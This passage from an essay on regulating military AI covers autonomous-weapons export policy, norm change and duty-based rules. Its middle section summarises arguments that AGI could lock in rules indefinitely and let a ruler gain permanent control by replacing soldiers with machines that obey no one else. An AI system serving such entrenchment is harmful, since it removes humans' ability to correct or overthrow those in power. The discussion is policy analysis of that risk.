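Reinterpretation can also restore a restriction. A later government could decide, without rewording the directive, that human judgment requires a minimum amount of time and evidence for each target. But it couldn't recall drones its predecessor had exported, and Congress might have legislated by then. Senator Tom Cotton has introduced a bill that would make the 2025 drone policy permanent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Shift in Drone Export Policy to Open New Markets, State Department Says* (2025).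 Chris Coons, a co-sponsor, also wants to write the Pentagon's human judgment standard into law.

### What a disaster can do

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) thinks that major change in global institutions needs a crisis. He points out in *Architecture Without an Architect* that the League of Nations followed one world war and the United Nations another, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He allows for exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, which governments agreed on fairly quickly.

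The landmine ban is another partial exception, because no single disaster prompted it. Disasters also often fail to change a norm. Navies, for example, kept automated air defence after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. An accident is most likely to change a practice when people agree on its cause and someone has already worked out an alternative. If an accident involved targeting software, people would often dispute the cause, and the army involved would hold most of the evidence.

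Wars can also make governments more permissive. Chesterman observes that many governments feared autonomous weapons would become normal, yet quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them out of sympathy for its cause. If a government they disliked had been the first widely reported to use them, they might have reacted very differently, and other states might now find such weapons harder to justify.

Attention can fade quickly too. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, several governments set up AI safety institutes. Within two years Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of theirs, and the next big summit was called the "AI Action Summit". If campaigners wait for a disaster before they start drafting a treaty, governments may have lost interest by the time it is ready.

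### Who has to win every vote

People who want to change an international norm usually have to get through several stages, and their opponents can stop them at any one. They must get the subject onto an agenda, agree on a definition, adopt a text, persuade governments to ratify it and get armies to comply. If they have a 70% chance at each of these five stages, they have about a 17% chance overall.

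Opponents of a new restriction often have better resources than its supporters. A drone manufacturer or an autonomous warfare command has a large stake in one rule and can work on it for years. The civilians who might benefit from the restriction are scattered, often live in another country, and may not know they are at risk.

Whoever defends the existing rule has the advantage, whether that rule is permissive or strict. A company that wanted to sell blinding lasers would face the same obstacles as people trying to tighten a permissive rule. The advantage depends on who can change the rule. One defence secretary can loosen an internal policy, so people who want to keep it strict have no veto. The landmine convention's remaining members likewise could not stop five others from leaving.

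The permission to use autonomous weapons is unusually hard to remove. No treaty grants it, so no state can end it by withdrawing from one, and under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), states can restrict it only by consensus.

### Fast progress dates the rules

Rapid progress in AI should make some norms easier to change, because it makes their definitions outdated. A rule that covers drones able to fly for more than a set time, or software trained with more than a set amount of computing power, may soon cover toys or miss the most dangerous weapons. Governments then have to reconsider the rule.

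Some governments already revise their export controls regularly. American law requires periodic reviews of the list of military goods that need an export licence. *Department of State Issues Final Rule Effective Sept. 15, 2025, Updating ITAR* (2025) describes one revision that removed lead-free birdshot and some equipment for resisting the jamming of satellite navigation, and added large uncrewed submarines with certain military features. China announced new drone export thresholds on 19 October 2026, to take effect 30 days later. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reports that China tightened controls on some higher-risk items and eased them on others that civilians now commonly use.

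Unlike the missile regime, both governments could act alone. By 2017 the regime's main threshold was already 34 years out of date. Fast progress therefore threatens the international rules most, because governments revise them much more slowly than engineers can build something new.

### Could AI hold a rule in place?

Advanced AI might also make norms far more durable than any in history. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to preserve an institution's goals for millions of years. One of its examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

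1. An institution could record a rule in AI systems that understand its purpose, and keep copies of them in many places.
2. It could build other AI systems that reliably try to carry out the rule.
3. It could keep those systems from drifting, by testing them, resetting them and consulting an unchanged copy of the original.
4. If it were powerful enough, it could stop anyone else from overthrowing it.

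If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted, the chance that a majority will be corrupted is about 1 in 100,000. But copying doesn't help if the original's interpretation of the rule was wrong, because all five copies will contain the same mistake.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill writes that a dominant power could train an AGI to enforce its constitution and make sure that every military and police AI obeyed it. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty the same way, provided each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were built to respect it.

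Coups and revolutions have often succeeded because soldiers joined them or stood aside. If a dictator replaced those soldiers with machines that obeyed no one else, that limit on the dictator's power would disappear. Whom military AI obeys may therefore matter more in the long run than whether a person approves each target.

MacAskill also argues that a ruler could reach permanent control in stages. A government might secure itself for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power shrinks fast enough from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government has a 53% chance of surviving the first six periods, or 630 years, and its chance of surviving eventually falls to zero. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, its chance of surviving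 never falls below 81%.

### The weakest steps

Finnveden and colleagues consider the second and third steps less certain than the other two. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably pursue a chosen goal, but they argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods and would not have to outperform less careful rivals.

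That reply depends on the fourth step. A country in an arms race can't risk being slow, and unless it is dominant, it can't stop its rivals from using faster methods. The argument is therefore much stronger for a world with one dominant power than for today's world, where governments are writing rules for military AI.

A treaty between rivals would not require either to dominate, but it would be extremely hard to verify. Inspectors would have to find every military AI system and understand what each was trying to do, and one hidden force could be enough to defeat the treaty. Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty they call the power shift problem. If one state becomes far more powerful, the consequences of breaking its promises may seem trivial to it. An AI-enforced treaty might solve this, but both states would have to hand enforcement to AI before the shift, while the technology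 was new and neither had much reason to trust it.

Interpretation is another weak point. Suppose an AI has to enforce a rule on human control, and a century later operators rely on an AI adviser they almost never contradict. Someone would have to explain this to the original copy of the AI before asking whether it still counts as human control, and the explanation could influence the answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and having them debate the question. That should reduce the problem, but the copies might still disagree, and the institution would then have to choose between their answers.

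It is also unclear how many leaders would want lock-in. MacAskill thinks that some people would try, since rulers have so often tried to entrench themselves, but says he is not confident that it will happen. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called his own earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and named it as a weak point in his case for the importance of this century. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but it is mainly about what would be feasible and leaves the question of likelihood mostly open.

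These writers also use "lock-in" more broadly than people who study weapons norms usually do. They call a feature of the world locked in once its long-run outcome is much less uncertain. A rule that a dictator could change but never will can count as locked in, even if nobody with power is dissatisfied with it.

If people can eventually use AI to enforce a norm, an early military norm would have to last on its own only until then, which may not be long. MacAskill suggests that the American founders could shape the distant future in this way if their constitution survives until AI can preserve it. But whoever gained that power could rewrite the old rules first, so a norm that survived until then could still be dropped.

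### When to write the rule

The British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change its course fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, they depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

Governments have regulated some technologies too early and others too late. Chesterman says that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research because of restrictions it imposed in 2001, and that two decades of inaction on social media left governments struggling with its harms. Early laws can also cover too much. Under a literal reading of a 1984 American computer crime law, people could be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse.

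An early rule on military AI could prove too strict or too permissive. If software becomes much better than soldiers at telling combatants from civilians, requiring a person to choose each target could lead to more civilian deaths. If governments let software choose targets now and it proves unreliable in a new kind of war, they may no longer have the operators to replace it.

Whether a government should act early depends on how confident it is and how easily it could correct a mistake. Suppose it is 70% sure that its preferred rule is right and would know for certain in five years. The costs below are invented.

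| Choice | Cost if the rule is right | Cost if the rule is wrong | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a fixed rule now | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Wait five years | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Adopt a revisable rule now | 0 | 30 | 9 |

Waiting causes a loss of 20 either way, because forces get used to unregulated practice in the meantime. Waiting is still better than a fixed rule unless the government is more than 80% sure, but a revisable rule is better than waiting if the government is more than one-third sure.

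But a rule that is easy to correct is also easy to weaken. Suppose a later government has a 25% chance of abandoning a good rule, causing a loss of 60. That adds 10.5 to the average loss from the revisable rule and brings it to 19.5, almost the same as the loss from waiting. The case for acting early therefore depends on making the rule easier to correct than to weaken.

### Rules about duties

One way to do this is to regulate people's duties rather than a named technology. In *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), according to Chesterman's review, Matthijs Maas is sceptical of banning AI techniques because armies and civilians use the same ones and the techniques don't correspond neatly to particular harms. Maas would focus on capabilities instead. A rule about human duties goes further, since it can apply whatever the machine can do.

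| Possible rule | What happens when the technology changes | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| No neural networks in targeting | Misses new methods and may ban safer ones | Use a different kind of software |
| No weapon that can select its own targets | Still applies | Keep that ability switched off until a war |
| An operator must identify each target and be able to stop the attack | Still applies | Count a few seconds' glance as identification |

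The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a broad rule can also be firm. It bans all toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes such as industry and medicine, so a newly invented poison is illegal as a weapon from the start. Inspectors use separate lists of chemicals to watch, which members can update without amending the whole treaty. In 2019 members added the Novichok nerve agents, which the ban already covered, after one was used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018.

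The missile regime has a similar provision. Members must be able to control the export of an unlisted item if they have told the exporter it may be intended for delivering nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Members haven't had to reinterpret this provision to deal with drones, because it depends on the buyer's purpose and not on weight or range. But how well it works depends on the government's information about that purpose.

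A rule on human control could follow the same plan. The main text would require an operator to identify each target and be able to stop the attack. An annex would set out what counts as enough time, evidence and communication for each type of weapon, and experts could revise it every two or three years. A missile defence crew would need different standards from an analyst choosing buildings to bomb. The annex would make it harder to claim that a glance counts as identification. Governments would have to decide whether experts could revise it by majority vote. If they insisted on consensus, the annex might become as outdated as the 500 kg threshold.

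Expiry dates could also help if they applied to permissions. A defence ministry could approve an autonomous weapon for three years instead of indefinitely. To renew the approval, the officers who wanted to keep the weapon would have to present its record of errors and persuade the reviewers. If they failed, the approval would end. A ministry could do this without waiting for a treaty, but it would have to keep enough operators trained to take over from the weapon. Otherwise, its reviewers would find it very hard to refuse a renewal.
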